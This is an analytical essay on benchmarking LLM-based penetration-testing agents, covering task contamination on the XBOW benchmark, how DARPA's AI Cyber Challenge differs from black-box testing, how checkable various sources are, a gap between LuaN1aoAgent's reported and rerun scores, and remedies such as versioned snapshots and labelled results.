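A developer can read a task, see why the agent fails, and change an instruction or add a stored attack until it succeeds. This in effect fits the system to the task, even if the model was never trained on it. XBOW's canary string does not prevent this, because it is meant only to keep the tasks out of models' training data.

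Such an advantage might explain some of the lead of the four systems that beat both plain coding agents, and a lack of practice might partly explain the low scores of PentestGPT and VulnBot. PentestGPT's paper came out before XBOW published its tasks, and VulnBot's preprint came out only about two months after. But the advantage would strengthen the finding that nine of the 13 harnesses scored below both plain agents, because some of the nine may have had it and still scored lower.

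An evaluator could run the same code on web tasks written after the repositories' last changes. If CTFSOLVER and LuaN1aoAgent still led on those tasks, practice could not be the reason.

### Why the AI Cyber Challenge is a different kind of contest

Besides Tencent's competition, Peng and colleagues mention the AI Cyber Challenge as a source of new systems. It is run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its entries do a different job. They read the source code of open-source programs, find flaws, demonstrate each flaw with an input that triggers it, and write a repair.

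Systems entered in DARPA's contest start with the source code, which a black-box tester does not get, and never have to explore a network or take over a machine. A high placing is therefore evidence of skill at auditing and repairing programs more than at penetration testing.

The boundary is less clear in white-box tests, where a system that audits source code well could help testers choose what to attack. Reviewers also disagree about where it lies. Peng and colleagues exclude code auditing. He and colleagues exclude papers that contain only static analysis (examining code without running it), but include a benchmark called CyberGym-E2E, whose 920 tasks run from finding a vulnerability to patching it, which is close to what DARPA asked for. Someone comparing success rates from the two studies should first check whether the tasks came with source code.

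### What a reader can check

The table sets out what each kind of source usually allows a reader to verify.

| Source | A reader can usually check | A reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper with code | The method, the code, and the result if the model and targets still exist | That the released code is the version in the paper |
| Peer-reviewed paper without code | Whether the method and arithmetic make sense | That the system works as described |
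| Preprint | The same as for a paper, depending on whether there is code; sometimes earlier drafts | That the authors have found their own mistakes |
| Repository without a paper | What the code does now, and often its history of changes | Any success rate in the description |
| Competition entry | The placing, and the code or logs if released | That the public code is what competed, and how much the team spent |
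| Commercial product | Its behaviour, if the customer can test it on a suitable target | The developer's success rates and the amount of human help |
| Unreleased model in a private test | Whether the published numbers are consistent | Nearly everything else, including the target and the settings |

The order reflects how easily outsiders can check the work, not its quality. A government institute's private test may be far more careful than a student's public repository, and a reader may reasonably believe it more. But anyone with enough time can find a mistake in the repository, while a mistake in the private test will probably stay hidden unless the institute finds it.

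LuaN1aoAgent scored much lower in a repeat test than its description reports. The description gives a score of 90% on the benchmark's 104 tasks and names DeepSeek V3.2, the model that Peng and colleagues also used. When they ran the system on a selection of those tasks, it succeeded 68% of the time. Their selection had a larger share of hard tasks, but this explains little of the gap. At the rates they measured for easy, medium and hard tasks, LuaN1aoAgent would score about 72% on all 104, assuming the difficulty labels match those of the full set.

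The developers' figure could still be correct. They may have used a later version, allowed several attempts, or set a larger budget, and 44 runs leave a wide margin of error. Readers would need the developers' logs and settings to tell which explanation is right, and the one-line claim includes neither.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to treat every comparison as a dated snapshot and keep the exact code that was tested. Peng and colleagues describe their list as a snapshot, but their references identify most of the repositories by a web address and the year 2026, which does not fix the version. GitCode's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*, a copy of PentestGPT's repository, contains a redesign with its own XBOW tests and plain-agent baseline. Someone who downloads "PentestGPT" today may get a system that has little in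 common with the one in the 2024 paper.

Saving the repository may not be enough, because Tinyctfer's instructions download a separate software image labelled "latest", so an old copy of the code could run with a newer image. A complete snapshot has to include such parts, but nobody outside Anthropic can preserve the service behind Claude Code. The snapshot also goes out of date. By the time Peng and colleagues had finished reading their logs, the second hackathon had taken place or was about to.

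A continuously updated comparison would solve that problem, and Peng and colleagues plan to maintain one. The model fees are manageable, at just over 2,500 dollars for the whole study. Reading the logs is the slow part, since one session can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. Each new system adds 44 runs. Tencent Cloud lists public code for at least seven second-edition entries, which would mean 308 more logs. At the pace of the original study, the whole group of reviewers would need over three weeks to read them.

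Language models could read some of the logs, but Peng and colleagues found that they do not reliably identify the decisive moments in very long ones. If the tasks are fixed, developers can also prepare for them once they know which 22 determine their rank. Changing the tasks would mean rerunning every older system.

Labelling results takes much less work, because a reviewer can do it without running anything. A comparison could mark each score as reported by the developer, rerun by someone else with the developer's code, or repeated with independently built materials. Readers would then see that LuaN1aoAgent's 90% and 68% are different kinds of evidence. The label should give the version and the date, because a successful rerun of last year's code does not guarantee the same result from this year's. Some readers may take "reported" to mean "doubtful", which would be unfair to small teams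 whose work nobody has had time to repeat. Even so, this remedy gives the most information for the least effort.

A 2024 system may look weak only because its model was weak. Rerunning it on a newer model shows whether its design is still useful, as Peng and colleagues did when they ran PentestGPT on DeepSeek-V3.2. But developers build harnesses around the faults of the models they have. A harness that splits a task into very small steps may have helped GPT-4 but may hold back a newer model that can manage the whole task. Adapting the harness removes this handicap but creates a new system, as happened when GH05TCREW replaced PentestGPT's human operator. The fairest course is to report results for both the unchanged and adapted versions, which roughly doubles the cost, and to include the original model while its provider still offers it.

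The research question determines how strict the inclusion rules should be. A researcher who wants to know whether a planner or a knowledge base helps must be able to remove it and read the logs, so closed systems are of little use, and it matters less if the systems are a year old. A company or government that wants to know what attackers might soon be able to do cannot wait for public code and peer review, so it has to include private tests and commercial claims, with labels that show how little of them outsiders have checked. Using one list for both purposes leads to mistakes, such as treating the best score among 13 open-source systems from 2025 as the limit of what autonomous testing can do.
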